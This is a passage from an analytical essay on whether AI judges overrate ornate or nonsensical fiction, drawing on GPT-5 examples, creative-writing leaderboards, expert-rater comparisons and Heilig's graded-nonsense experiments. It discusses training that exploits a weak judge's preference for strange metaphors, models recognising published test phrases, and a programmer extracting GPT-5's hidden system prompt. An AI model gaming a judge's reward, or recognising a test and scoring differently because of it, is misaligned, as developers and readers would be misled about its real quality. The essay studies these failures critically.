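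OpenAI soon let users check which model had answered them, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-5s Are Alive* (2025). Programmers who bypassed ChatGPT and its router still lacked full control of the prompt. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison describes asking the model for the date through OpenAI's programming interface. The model answered correctly even after he had supplied other instructions, so OpenAI was apparently adding text to every request. Another programmer extracted hidden text that began with the date. A style instruction in such a prompt could alter a model's fiction without any change in its training, although nothing suggests that this prompt contained an instruction to use strange metaphors.

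### Metaphors that resist paraphrase

A deeper objection is that Heilig judged literary prose by the wrong standard. Good metaphors often convey something that would be lost in a paraphrase, and some writers deliberately write lines that can't be paraphrased at all. The French surrealist Paul Éluard began a 1929 poem by saying that the earth is blue like an orange, and readers have admired the line for nearly a century even though oranges aren't blue.

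The objection is valid but limited. It rules out the simplest test of nonsense, which is whether anyone can restate a phrase in plain words. But a line that resists paraphrase can still serve a purpose in the text around it. Éluard insists in his next line that words do not lie, which signals that the poem will follow its own logic. Emily Dickinson's "Hope is the thing with feathers" has almost the same grammar as the line about the dress. Her poem then makes the thing a bird, which perches in the soul, sings without words and keeps singing through a gale. If the feathers were replaced with buttons, the rest of the poem would no longer make sense.

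In GPT-5's line about the pop filter, a narrator describes an ordinary action, and the words "as if" lead readers to expect a resemblance that they would not expect in a surrealist poem. A fair test would therefore be whether the story uses the comparison, for instance by returning to it or by revealing something about the narrator that explains it. Judging this requires the whole story, which is another reason to prefer complete texts to isolated sentences.

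Readers also need to limit their charity, because a determined interpreter can find depth anywhere. Hannes Bajohr (2026) gives an example in *Probabilistische Intuition*, an essay on how people read machine-written text. In a 1978 *Nancy* comic strip panel, Sluggo holds up a tin of bait and says in a thick Bronx accent, "They pay me in woims". He means worms, and that is the whole joke. A 2023 blog post, written wholly or largely by a language model, did not identify the word. It suggested that "woims" might be a private joke from Reddit or a blend of "warm coins". It then invoked the novelist and critic Umberto Eco to argue that the ambiguity lets readers connect "woims" with their own struggles over work, identity and meaning.

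Bajohr leaves open whether this counts as a reading. It has the form of one, but the same argument would work for any misprint. A judge that reasoned this way would be useless for telling a line by Éluard from an accidental one, since it would find both rich in possibilities. The blog post shows why the ability to explain a metaphor is poor evidence that the metaphor means anything, whether the explanation comes from a judge or from a person defending it. It doesn't show that the models Heilig consulted read this way.

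### What other users found

Opinions of GPT-5's writing differed from the start. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5 Is Here*, a launch review, called it the best model in the world at coding but concluded that it "still sucks at creative writing". Mowshowitz listed better writing and fewer false statements as the new models' two big gains. These judgements may not conflict, because Mowshowitz was assessing writing in general, and a model can improve at emails and reports while its stories get worse.

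Before the launch, OpenAI quietly released an early version of GPT-5 for testing under the name Horizon Alpha. A commenter on *GPT-5s Are Alive* had been a big fan of its creative writing, but found neither the standard nor the reasoning model released in August quite as good. If others had measured the same decline, it would suggest that the problem came from something OpenAI changed late in development, possibly the reward. One person's informal test isn't enough to establish that, and Horizon Alpha may have been a different variant rather than an earlier stage of the same model.

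Another user, who had been polishing a story drafted by the model, had a more mixed view. The user called "insect yelling at a microscope" typical of the similes the model now often used, which were close to right but still wrong. The image has some logic, since an insect under a microscope is tiny, trapped and under observation, but yelling at the instrument is odd to picture. The same user thought the last sentence of the passage was terrific and that the model now consistently produced lines that good. Another reader agreed that the phrasing was surprisingly good, but still found more eyeball kicks than in human prose.

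This account is less bleak than Heilig's two examples, but it also fits his explanation. If a judge rewarded striking phrases and overlooked most of the ones that didn't work, the model's tendency to write such phrases would produce both its best and its worst sentences.

### The sampling temperature

Some users looked for a cause outside training. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 has a temperature issue*, one user thought that the reasoning version of GPT-5 made interesting plot decisions and liked that it would write several thousand words at once. But the user found that its prose sounded off, even in tasks unrelated to fiction, and blamed a high sampling temperature for what they called "light nonsense".

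The temperature controls how adventurous a model is when it picks the next token. The model gives every possible token a probability, and the software then draws one at random. If $q_i$ is the original probability of token $i$, the probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{q_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely token, and as the temperature approaches 0 the model almost always chooses it. Higher temperatures make unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. The table uses invented probabilities for a model completing "'In a moment' is a … without buttons" with only three words to choose from.

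| Next word | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| coat | 91% | 70% | 59% |
| dress | 7% | 20% | 25% |
| river | 2% | 10% | 16% |

At a temperature of 0.5, the model nearly always writes the version that makes sense, but at 1.5 it writes one of the others about 40% of the time. A long story contains thousands of such choices, and after a bad one the model has to continue from what it has written. Too high a temperature could therefore produce sentences that start well and go wrong at a single word, much like the line about the dress.

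The forum user set the temperature to 0 on GPT-5-chat, another version of the model, and this seemed to fix most of the problems. But the user had changed both the model and the temperature, so either change could have been responsible. GPT-5-chat also refused to write more than a few paragraphs, which left fewer chances for mistakes. A proper test would give one model the same prompts at several temperatures and have readers count the failed metaphors in texts of equal length.

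Randomness also fits Heilig's examples imperfectly. Random sampling should spoil plain sentences as often as literary ones, and it wouldn't by itself lead a model to compare pop filters with dentistry or define an everyday expression as an item of clothing. The probabilities must already favor such constructions before the software samples from them, and training changes those probabilities. The two explanations could both be partly true, with training making striking phrases more likely and the temperature setting increasing the chance of a wrong word. Temperature also doesn't explain why Claude admired the result.

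## Fiction leaderboards graded by models, compared with expert readers, 2025 and 2026

Heilig himself chose the GPT-5 passages whose prose Claude praised. Public leaderboards also use models as judges, but on a far larger scale. Dozens of models write fiction for the same prompts, other models grade the results, and the grades determine the ranking. If model judges generally overrate ornate and incoherent prose, professional writers should disagree with these rankings, especially about the most ornate stories.

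### How EQ-Bench scores a story

EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3, by the developer Samuel Paech, is a popular model-graded fiction leaderboard. A Japanese guide, *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?* ("What is Creative Writing v3?"), quotes the project's explanation that it needed a third version because the judge could no longer tell the best models apart. The new prompts therefore call for things that models do badly, such as humour, romance, movement through a physical space and unusual first-person narrators. The prompts are meant to expose weaknesses, so a model's entries may not be its best work.

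A model answers 32 prompts three times each, at a fairly low sampling temperature of 0.7, to produce 96 texts. A version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet scores each text separately against a rubric, and these scores give a first estimate of the model's rank. The judge then compares the model's texts with those of models ranked near it, pairing texts written for the same prompt. Glicko, a rating system devised for chess, turns the wins and losses into a rating, with clear wins counting for more than narrow ones. The comparisons continue until the ratings settle. The leaderboard fixes DeepSeek-R1 at 1500 points and a small Mistral model at 200 to keep the scale stable as new models are added.

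*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reprints a lightly adapted version of the instructions for these comparisons. The judge must pick a winner on each of nine criteria, with no draws, and show the margin with one to five plus signs. Six criteria are merits: convincing characters, originality, writing quality, coherence, following the prompt, and atmosphere. On the other three, the winner is the story that better avoids clichés, "flowery verbosity & show-offy vocab maxxing", and "gratuitous metaphor or poetic overload". The coherence criterion also mentions metaphor, alongside plot and the characters' choices.

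Paech had therefore anticipated Heilig's complaint and told the judge to check for the fault. EQ-Bench's separate benchmark for long stories does the same, with "Purple Prose" and "Forced Poetry or Metaphor" among the twelve dimensions that *POLARIS* (2026) lists. Such instructions can make a judge check for a fault, but they can't ensure that it detects the fault or gives it more weight than everything else it rewards in a story.

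Models often win comparisons by writing more, so the leaderboard cuts every text to 4,000 characters and tells the judge not to penalise the abrupt ending. It also shows each pair in both orders, because judges can favour a story for its position. But 4,000 characters is about 700 words, so a judge would have missed more than a third of Altman's 1,184-word story of March 2025. The cut can hide a passage that later shows the purpose of an odd metaphor, or the failures of a story that began well.

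The project admits to other biases that it doesn't control. The judge may give higher scores to its own company's models and to writing that uses the stock phrases of AI. The guide quotes the project's warning that the leaderboard "doesn't represent your taste".

The aggregator site LLM Stats' *Creative Writing v3* ranks xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking first among 13 models with 1,721.9 points, just ahead of the standard Grok 4.1 with 1,708.6. The third entry scores 87.5, evidently on another scale, so the order below the top two means little.

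### Lech Mazur's panel of graders

In Lech Mazur's story benchmark, a model must write a short story that uses ten given elements, including a character, an object, a concept, a setting and a motivation. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes the version whose last ranking appeared on 8 August 2025, the day after GPT-5's release. Each model wrote 500 stories of 400 to 500 words. Seven language models graded every story from 0 to 10 on 16 questions, and each writing model's score was the average of its grades.

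Using a panel reduces the effect of any one judge's quirks on the ranking, but not the effect of a weakness that all seven share, which is what Heilig suspected. The scoring also gave little weight to coherence. Ten of the 16 questions were about how well the story incorporated its required elements, and these made up 62.5% of the score if every question counted equally. The task may also encourage odd metaphors, since comparing a random object to a random concept is a quick way to fit both into 500 words.

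A later version had 18 questions and longer stories. Motwani and colleagues give its formula, in which $Q_1$ to $Q_8$ are the grades for the main aspects of the story and $E_1$ to $E_{10}$ are the grades for the required elements:

$$\text{Score} = \left(\frac{0.6}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sqrt{Q_i} + \frac{0.4}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\sqrt{E_j}\right)^2$$

Because of the square roots, a low grade lowers the score more than it would in an ordinary average, but only slightly more. If a story gets 9 for everything except plot and coherence, where it gets 1, the expression in brackets is 3 − 0.075 × (3 − 1) = 2.85, and the score is 2.85² = 8.12. A story that got 8 on every question would score 8 and rank below it. So even graders that recognised incoherence perfectly could have put an incoherent story near the top.

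In April 2026 Mazur replaced the grades with comparisons between pairs of stories, again judged by models. GPT-5.4 took the first two places, at its highest and medium reasoning settings, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6. GPT-5 was not among the 23 models rated, but its close successor GPT-5.2 came fifth. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was 15th and Grok 4.1 Fast 18th.

Grok's results do not fit well with any theory that all model judges share one taste, because another Grok model leads the EQ-Bench list. Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok 4.1 Thinking are different versions, and the tasks also differ, but the gap between their results is wide.

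A high place on either leaderboard partly reflects general ability. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, compared rankings of models with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The correlation was 0.77 for EQ-Bench and 0.47 for Mazur's benchmark, where 1 is a perfect correlation. It was highest, at 0.87, for the creative writing ranking of Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote. A strong model can therefore do well on a fiction leaderboard without being especially good at fiction, and two leaderboards can agree mainly because both rank strong models highly.

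Schapiro and colleagues also had models take the Divergent Association Task, which asks for ten nouns as different from one another as possible. They found that a model's score predicted its place on all three leaderboards, even after they controlled for general ability.

| Correlation with the ten-noun task | Who judges the stories | Before allowing for general ability | After |
|---|---|---|---|
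| EQ-Bench | A model | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Mazur's benchmark | Several models | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users | 0.49 | 0.39 |

Eyeball kicks also depend on unlike things, so this pattern, with a stronger link where models do the judging, could come from a judge that overrates eyeball kicks or from one with a sound taste for inventive writing. The differences between the rows are also uncertain, since some comparisons involved fewer than 25 models. The task may have little to do with imagination, since GPT-5.4 scored highest at finding unrelated nouns but included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists.

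### Professional writers as judges

The most direct challenge to these rankings comes from Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation to AI developers and so stands to gain if those developers stop trusting model judges. For its leaderboard, Hemingway-bench, it recruited screenwriters, poets, speechwriters, copyeditors and other experienced writers. They made more than 5,000 comparisons between two responses without knowing which models wrote them. They rated each response overall and on eight aspects, including coherence, creativity and verbosity, and explained their choices.

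Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 took the first three places on Hemingway-bench. The experts found GPT-5.2, used through OpenAI's API, excellent at emails and marketing copy but weaker at more creative tasks. Mazur's graders held nearly the opposite view, ranking GPT-5.2 fifth and Gemini 3.1 Pro 15th, though both groups rated Claude highly. The comparison is loose because the two rankings tested different versions of Gemini Pro, and Hemingway-bench covers business documents and everyday messages as well as stories.

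Surge also checked EQ-Bench's scoring against its experts and reported that the two agreed "as little as 43% of the time". Random choices between two stories would agree with the experts half the time, so a rate consistently below 50% would mean that the scoring tends to favor the stories experts liked less. But "as little as" indicates that 43% is the lowest of several figures, and Surge gives neither the others nor the number of comparisons behind this one. With only 100 comparisons, random choices would produce a rate that low about one time in ten, and the lowest of several such results could easily be 43% by chance. With 1,000 comparisons, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

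The mix of prompts may have lowered the figure too. In one of Surge's examples, a distraught mother wants help with a text message to her partner. The experts preferred a clear, firm message by GPT-5.2 Chat to a stiff one that contradicted the prompt. EQ-Bench's judge favoured the stiff one, partly because it created a richer "world and atmosphere". That is a poor reason to prefer a text message, but Paech designed the criteria for fiction, so an unsuitable rubric could explain the mistake as well as a poor judge could.

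### The Rita Mae Brown story

Another of Surge's examples is fiction and closely resembles what Heilig described. The prompt was for a short story about going from high school to college, in the style of the American novelist Rita Mae Brown. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one version, and the other came from a model that Surge identifies only as second on EQ-Bench at the time.

Several experts read both stories, and all preferred Gemini's. One counted four metaphors in the first five sentences of the other story and called its literary devices "nonsensical", citing "More like a hound circling a tree, nose to bark, tail to the past." The final paragraph reused so many earlier metaphors that it sounded like gibberish to this reader. The story also strayed from its subject and ended years after college, when the narrator had a law degree, two novels and an ex-wife.

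"Nonsensical" is slightly harsh for the line about the hound. A dog with its nose against a tree does point its tail at whatever is behind it, and people commonly speak of the past as behind them. But a hound circling a tree is hunting for something, which makes it an odd image for someone who has left the past behind. The last phrase changes a direction in space into one in time, and readers gain nothing from working that out.

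EQ-Bench's judge chose this story over Gemini's. Surge published its verdict on each criterion.

| Criterion | Story the judge preferred | Plus signs |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | Ornate | 5 |
| Interesting and original | Ornate | 4 |
| Writing quality | Ornate | 4 |
| Coherence | Ornate | 3 |
| Following the prompt | Ornate | 4 |
| World and atmosphere | Ornate | 4 |
| Avoids clichés | Ornate | 4 |
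| Avoids verbosity | Gemini's | 1 |
| Avoids poetic overload | Gemini's | 2 |

The judge gave Gemini's story the advantage on verbosity and poetic overload, the two criteria Paech had added to catch overwriting, but there are nine criteria in all. When Motwani and colleagues used a version of this prompt, they added up the plus signs to find the winner. By that method, the ornate story wins 28 to 3. It would still have won 28 to 10 if the judge had given Gemini's story the full five plus signs on both overwriting criteria.

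The judge's rating for coherence is more damaging. A reader can reasonably enjoy a story despite its excesses, but the judge also rated the ornate story as more coherent, on a criterion that mentions metaphor, although an expert had singled out the story's metaphors as senseless. The judge seems to have detected that there was too much poetic language, but not that some of it failed. Such a judge would still penalise a model for the excess, but EQ-Bench's criteria would give that penalty little weight.

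Truncation may partly explain why the judge missed faults that the expert found. Two of the expert's complaints, the gibberish in the final paragraph and the leap to life after college, concern the end of the story. If the story was longer than 4,000 characters and Surge used the standard procedure, the judge never received the end. Truncation can't explain why the judge accepted the opening, where the expert had already counted four metaphors.

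The example shows that a model judge can rate a story with senseless metaphors above a plainer one, even on coherence. But Surge chose it to make a point, as Heilig had chosen his sentences. It is evidence about GPT-5 only if GPT-5 is the model that Surge left unnamed.

### How often judges agree with people

Fein and colleagues tested model judges on a larger and more neutral sample, the 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories in the test set of *LitBench*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, matching the upvotes in 73% of pairs. DeepSeek-R1 reached 71% and GPT-4.1 70%, while the smallest models scored only 58% to 60%. Surge says that EQ-Bench's judge is based on Claude 3.7 (the Japanese guide names the later Claude Sonnet 4), so nearly the same model may have produced both the 73% and the 43%.

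Asking judges to explain their choices did not reliably make them more accurate. Accuracy fell from 78% to 72% when reward models were trained to write out their reasoning before naming the better story. Explanations that discussed plot led to the right answer most often.

These results make model judges look much better than Surge's figure does, but the test contained few stories of the kind in dispute. People wrote the stories, and in the 50 pairs the team read closely, incoherence generally didn't distinguish the losing stories, many of which were merely dry or unemotional. A judge could reach 73% on such pairs without having to tell a meaningful metaphor from an empty one. Upvotes also reflect what Reddit users enjoyed, which may differ from what expert readers enjoy.

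Model judges agreed less with human readers when the texts were written by models. In a July 2025 preprint, Fein and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance at predicting which of two new AI-written stories crowd-workers would prefer. The published 2026 version omits this result, so it deserves less weight than the others. The team's own reward model did only slightly better than chance on such stories.

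An appendix to the published version describes a harder test of that reward model, which was trained on Reddit users' preferences. The team ran it on five sets of text pairs that other researchers had assembled, largely from AI-written drafts and edited versions of them. Experts supplied many of the preferences. The model chose the preferred text 67% of the time on one set and between 47% and 54% of the time on the other four. Over all 4,435 pairs in those four sets, it was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing.

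No judge could agree with every reader, because readers disagree with one another. Motwani and colleagues had three native English speakers with professional creative writing experience compare 500 pairs of responses by small models. Any two of these readers agreed on the overall winner between 76.8% and 84.8% of the time. This is a rough upper limit for the figures below, although agreement would vary with the readers and the texts.

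| Judge | Texts | Whose preference | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reddit stories by people | Reddit users | 73% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | New stories by OpenAI models | Crowd-workers | About 50% |
| EQ-Bench's judge | AI responses to Surge's prompts | Professional writers | As low as 43% |
| Reward model trained on Reddit stories | Reddit stories by people | Reddit users | 78% |
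| The same reward model | New stories by OpenAI models | Crowd-workers | 56% |
| The same reward model | Five sets of largely AI-written text | Mostly experts | 47–67% |
| A second human annotator | Responses by small models | A first annotator | 77–85% |

The pattern fits Heilig's suspicion that model judges are unreliable on AI prose in particular, though part of it has a more ordinary explanation. Two stories that the same model wrote for the same prompt are often much alike, and any judge will do worse at choosing between them than between a popular Reddit story and an unpopular one. An agreement rate also doesn't show what kind of mistakes a judge makes. A judge that chose at random between similar stories would add noise to training but would not push a model in any direction. Heilig's effect requires mistakes that consistently favour ornament, as they did in the Rita Mae Brown example.

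Model judges can also correctly identify the better of two models while misjudging many individual stories. Motwani and colleagues trained a small model to write fiction, using the original version of the same model as the judge. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the trained model's story over the original model's in 73.9% of comparisons, and human annotators, working on a broader set of prompts, chose it in 70.5%. Of the qualities they rated, the annotators saw the least improvement in coherence, where they favored the trained model 61.5% of the time. Training with a model judge therefore improved stories for human readers here, at least for a weak model.

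### Counting stock phrases

To avoid the problem of taste, some rankings measure how much a model relies on expressions typical of AI writing. On NC-Bench's *AI-isms* ranking, GPT-5 came second out of 118 models, with a score of 92.05%. Four entries for the older GPT-4o placed between 102nd and 112th, with scores of around 72%. Gemini 3 Flash, which Surge's professional writers liked best, came 40th.

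NC-Bench's *AI-ism word frequency* measures how often words typical of AI writing occur. In the "Detailed Writing Rules" scenario, GPT-5 averaged 62.5% over five attempts, second only to a ByteDance model at 66.2%.

This is evidence that GPT-5 had largely stopped using the vocabulary of earlier models, an improvement for readers tired of echoes and whispers, but it doesn't show that the replacement words made sense. A program searching for stock AI words would not flag Heilig's examples, which were about a pop filter, a language's teeth and a dress without buttons.

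Counting how often each word appears in a story can't show whether its metaphors make sense, because that depends on how the words relate to one another and to the story. Shuffling all the nouns in a coherent story would turn it into gibberish without changing the counts. Counting phrases has the same problem. A program might mark a story down for "a tapestry of emotions", but if the model wrote "a tapestry of elbows" instead, the score would improve because that phrase isn't on the program's list.

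Making the list longer can't fix this, because a phrase is added only after models have overused it, so the list can't include nonsense that is new. EQ-Bench publishes a similar count, called a slop score, which has the same limitation.

GPT-5's high place also fits a rival to Heilig's explanation. If OpenAI penalised clichés during training, the model could have avoided the penalty by replacing familiar images with arbitrary ones. A simple program could have applied that penalty without a model judge.

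## Heilig's controlled test of nonsense, March 2026

Stories on a leaderboard differ in plot, length and characters as well as metaphors, so a judge's choice between two of them doesn't show what it was responding to. In his next experiment, Heilig removed most of these differences by making one short text stranger and stranger and asking OpenAI's models to score each version. The Star published a report on the experiment by the news agency AFP in March 2026.

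### From a wet street to the end of the world

The starting text is plain and easy to picture: "The man walked down the street. It was raining. He saw a surveillance camera." Heilig then wrote increasingly far-fetched variations, using words from categories such as bodily references, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon. The models rated them out of 10 for literary quality. He repeated the tests many times because a model can give the same sentence a 6 one time and an 8 the next.

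One of the most extreme versions begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash". The eschaton then pools in a void under a "fluorescent hum", and photons whisper prayers. Götterdämmerung, the twilight of the gods, is Wagner's opera about their downfall, and the eschaton is the end of the world in theology, Heilig's own field. The rest of the vocabulary comes from his categories. "Corpus" and "haemorrhaged" describe a bleeding body, "fluorescent hum" suggests a cheap office at night, and "cryptographic hash" is a term from computer security.

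A determined reader can find some meaning in this. "Corpus" can mean a collection of texts as well as a body, and a cryptographic hash turns a text of any length into a short code from which nobody can practically recover the original, so this might mean that an old story about the end of the gods has drained into a string of characters. But blood doesn't flow through a hash, and the end of the world is an event, which can't form a puddle. The man, the street and the rain are also gone, so the images have no scene to describe.

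The GPT models rated this phrase highly, and they consistently scored nonsense above plainer text. Heilig found the effect in models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which was then the newest. The Star's account gives no scores for the separate levels, so it doesn't show how large the effect was.

The effect also persisted when Heilig switched on the models' reasoning, the intermediate steps a model works through before it answers. Those steps give it a chance to detect that nothing can bleed through a hash. A model might instead use them to construct an interpretation, much as the blog post about "woims" did. Or it might detect the nonsense but not count it against the phrase's literary quality. A better prompt could probably fix the second problem more easily than the first.

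### Whether training could exploit the weakness

This result is better evidence for the second part of Heilig's charge than Claude's praise was, because the judges ranked nonsense above a text that made sense. It doesn't show that OpenAI used such scores as a reward, or that the scores shaped GPT-5's fiction.

Training cannot always exploit a weak judge, because it can reward only what the model's drafts contain. A model learning to write stories will almost never produce anything like the line about the hash, so the judge's scores for mildly strange prose matter more than its score for the most extreme phrase. The table shows two hypothetical judges.

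| Invented scores out of 10 | Steady rise | Late jump |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3 | 3 |
| One strained metaphor | 4 | 2 |
| Several strained metaphors | 5 | 2 |
| Mostly nonsense | 6 | 2 |
| Near-total nonsense | 7 | 7 |

Both judges score near-total nonsense above plain text. If the score rises steadily with strangeness, the strangest of sixteen drafts always scores highest, and training can lead the model all the way to near-total nonsense. If the score jumps only late, a slightly strange draft scores lower than a plain one, so training would push the model back towards plain prose long before it wrote anything that scored a 7. Heilig's graded versions are well suited to telling these cases apart, but this requires the average score at every level.

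Even a small rise in score could affect training. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), which compares automated judgements of research ideas with those of experts, reports that three model judges' ratings clustered around the upper middle of the scale. A 7 from such a judge may mean very little. But DeepSeek's method compares drafts only with one another, so a half-point difference is enough to decide which draft the model learns from.

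Heilig told AFP that the effect could pass from one version of a model to the next, because companies increasingly use models to judge each other's work during development. He saw support for this in his tests of successive versions. Inheritance could explain a weakness that lasts from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, but so could other things the versions may share, such as the same human ratings or similar initial training text.

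Models also had trouble with nonsense before anyone trained them in this way. In 2023 the psychologist Christopher Baldassano, Tal Golan and colleagues compared models' judgements of sentences with those of human participants. According to Manila Bulletin's *AI models struggle to identify nonsense, says study*, every model rated some sentences as meaningful that people thought were gibberish. GPT-2, one of the best, generally matched the human answers. It was a base model, without the post-training that makes an assistant, so its mistakes can't have come from a reward. The sentences weren't imitations of literature, and later models are far more capable, but some of the trouble with nonsense may come from learning to predict text.

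### Nonsense and ornament

Heilig's extreme phrase is meaningless, but it is also far more ornate than his starting text. A judge might have rewarded the ornament and ignored the nonsense, or penalised the nonsense less than it rewarded the ornament. Comparing four kinds of sentence would distinguish these possibilities. In the table, the sentences about the man on the street and the hash are Heilig's, and the other two are invented.

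| | Makes sense | Makes no sense |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The man walked down the street. | The man walked down the Tuesday. |
| Ornate | The camera turned its one wet eye to follow him. | Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash. |

Heilig's starting text is plain and makes sense, while his extreme phrase is ornate and doesn't, so comparing them changes both ornateness and sense at once. A judge that gave the wet eye 9 and the hash 7 would overrate ornament, but training against it could still teach a model to prefer metaphors that work. Training against a judge that gave both 7 wouldn't reward the model for making sense at all. Only the second judge would fully fit Heilig's description of one that can't reliably tell a meaningful metaphor from one that merely sounds meaningful.

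Heilig's starting text may also have been too weak a baseline. It is three flat statements, and a person asked to score it for literary quality might well give it a 2. A competent plain paragraph, with a small observation or a shift in thought, would be a fairer comparison. "Literary quality" can also mean either how good a piece of writing is or how much it resembles literature, and by the second standard a line about photons whispering prayers does better than one about a man seeing a camera.

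### People, other companies' models and other questions

The most important addition would be human raters who score the same texts under the same instructions. Haverals and Martin (2025) had already used a suitable design in *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*. They had 556 people and 13 models evaluate passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 ways, alongside versions by GPT-4. They were studying the effect of author labels, so the passages had true labels, false ones or none. But their material, like Heilig's, presents one dull event in many ways, and their method would show directly whether models favour far-fetched versions more than people do.

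These people would have to rate quality and meaning separately, because a respectable poem can get a low rating for sense. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), Czech readers gave modern poems by human authors an average of 1.61 for making sense and deliberate nonsense poems by human authors 1.71, a difference that was not statistically significant. With separate ratings, an AI judge's error would show up as high marks for texts that people find both senseless and bad.

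All the models in Heilig's March test came from OpenAI. If Claude and Gemini scored the same phrases similarly, the cause would probably be something the companies share, such as similar training text or human tastes. If only the GPT models preferred nonsense, that would point to OpenAI's own training. Adding other companies' models would be an easy control. *BenGER* (2026), a German test of legal reasoning, for example, compared six judges from five companies on the same set of answers.

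The wording of the request also matters, because model judges respond to information outside the text. *Machines Prefer Humans as Literary Authors* (Rospocher, Salgaro and Rebora, 2026) found that models rated identical stories higher when the prompt attributed them to a person. The newsletter essay *Next-Generation Large Language Models Still Aren't Beating "The Gap"* warns that a model will overrate writing it takes to be the user's own, and may be unfairly harsh if the prompt primes it to criticise. One of the essay's test prompts says that the publisher has published the text's author 14 times. Asking about the literary quality of a strange sentence also hints to the model that the sentence is literature.

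A better prompt might ask about meaning before asking for a score. The tester could have the judge restate a phrase in plain words in ten separate conversations, then compare the answers. All ten would agree about the man in the rain. They would probably differ on the line about the hash, as Michel predicted human admirers of OpenAI's story would. Some good lines would also fail, since not every metaphor can be paraphrased, but the tester would at least learn whether the high score was based on a consistent reading.

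*SAGE* (2026) describes a more elaborate procedure of this type for literary texts. The judge makes an initial assessment, checks it for projection bias, reviews whether the evidence is sufficient and then gives a verdict. The resulting ratings agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. But GPT-5-mini did all the rating, and judges can agree with one another even if they all prefer nonsense. The repetitions in Heilig's experiment have the same limit, since they show that the models' preference is stable but not whether it is sound.

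### Nonsense in an argument

Heilig also added nonsense to an argument and asked GPT to evaluate the result. The addition could push the model's response up or down.

Increases in score are more revealing than decreases, as an invented example shows. Suppose someone argues that a junction needs a traffic light because cars hit three cyclists there last year. Adding "Photons whisper across the asphalt's ledger" gives the council no further reason to install one. A reader could fairly mark the argument down for being less clear, but not mark it up. This result doesn't depend on Heilig's taste in the way the literary scores do, because people can check whether a sentence supports a conclusion, whereas they may never agree on whether it is beautiful.

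If particular kinds of nonsense reliably raised the score, training could lead a model to discover and produce more of them. Random scoring errors wouldn't push the model in any consistent direction. Heilig's result leaves both possibilities open.

Legal writing is a more realistic example of the problem, because it can sound authoritative even when the reasoning fails. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), researchers had models take the exam for membership of Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. GPT-4o gave the judgment written by GPT-4.1 a score of 88 out of 100. The researchers agreed that it was almost indistinguishable from a professional's work on the surface, but concluded that no model had written a judgment that was consistent, logically sound and grounded in the right provisions. They did not vary the style while holding the reasoning constant,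 as Heilig tried to do, so the high score could reflect GPT-4o's weak grasp of Polish law as much as a preference for authoritative-sounding prose.

*BenGER* reports more favourable results for GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-5.4 from the newest generation Heilig tested. The model marked solutions to German legal problems. Its marks correlated at 0.76 with the average of human reviewers who didn't know who had written each solution, and its overall average was almost identical to theirs. However, it was off by 2.7 points on a typical solution, on German law's grading scale of 0 to 18. A model can evidently be swayed by irrelevant ornament and still judge ordinary answers fairly well.

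GPT-5.4-mini did worse on solutions written by other models than on those written by people. Its correlation with human marks for the correctness of the result fell from 0.76 to 0.62. Compared with a single expert's marks, it passed a statistical test for replacing a human marker on the human-written solutions but failed on the machine-written ones. This doesn't prove that style caused the drop in agreement, but the text a judge marks during training is machine-written.

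### Test phrases that models come to recognise

GPT began to call some of Heilig's August phrases a "literary experiment", so a low score for them from a later model, such as GPT-6, may show only that the model recognises the test. It might still rate new nonsense of the same kind as highly as earlier models did.

The March phrases have the same problem, because newspapers in several countries printed AFP's report, including the starting text and the line about the hash. But Heilig's method makes replacements easy to produce, since a tester can draw new words from the same categories. Mixing old phrases with new ones would also show whether a model had merely learned the old ones, because it would mark those down and still score their unpublished equivalents highly. Even unpublished phrases are useful for only a limited time, because a tester has to send them to the company's model, and the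 company may train on what users send.

Users have also reported similar observations less formally. The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* says that ChatGPT rated the contest's AI-written fiction very highly. The newsletter's critic, who had just started reading the entries, thought they weren't slop but weren't especially good either. This fits Heilig's finding, but there was no plain text for comparison, and the stories presumably made much more sense than Heilig's nonsense texts.

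### Shevlin's reply

Henry Shevlin told AFP that almost all forms of intelligence and reasoning have blind spots and biases, so people should expect language models to have them too. He offered this as a general reason to doubt that people are very different from models.

Many anecdotes support his view. The judges of the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize chose a regional winner whose metaphors the essay *LLMs Are Revealing How Low the Bar Is* calls literally nonsensical. The essay adds that people write incoherent metaphors too.

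If Shevlin is right, Heilig's experiment still shows a fault in the judges, but it is weaker evidence for Heilig's explanation of GPT-5. Human raters with the same blind spot would have rewarded the same prose, so a company that replaced its model judges with people might see no improvement. But Michel and Mills show that some readers resist such prose, and a panel of people is likely to include a few of them, while ten thousand calls to one model all use the same judge. The same weakness can therefore do more harm in a model than in a crowd, even if the average person is no better at spotting nonsense.

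### Agents and automated peer review

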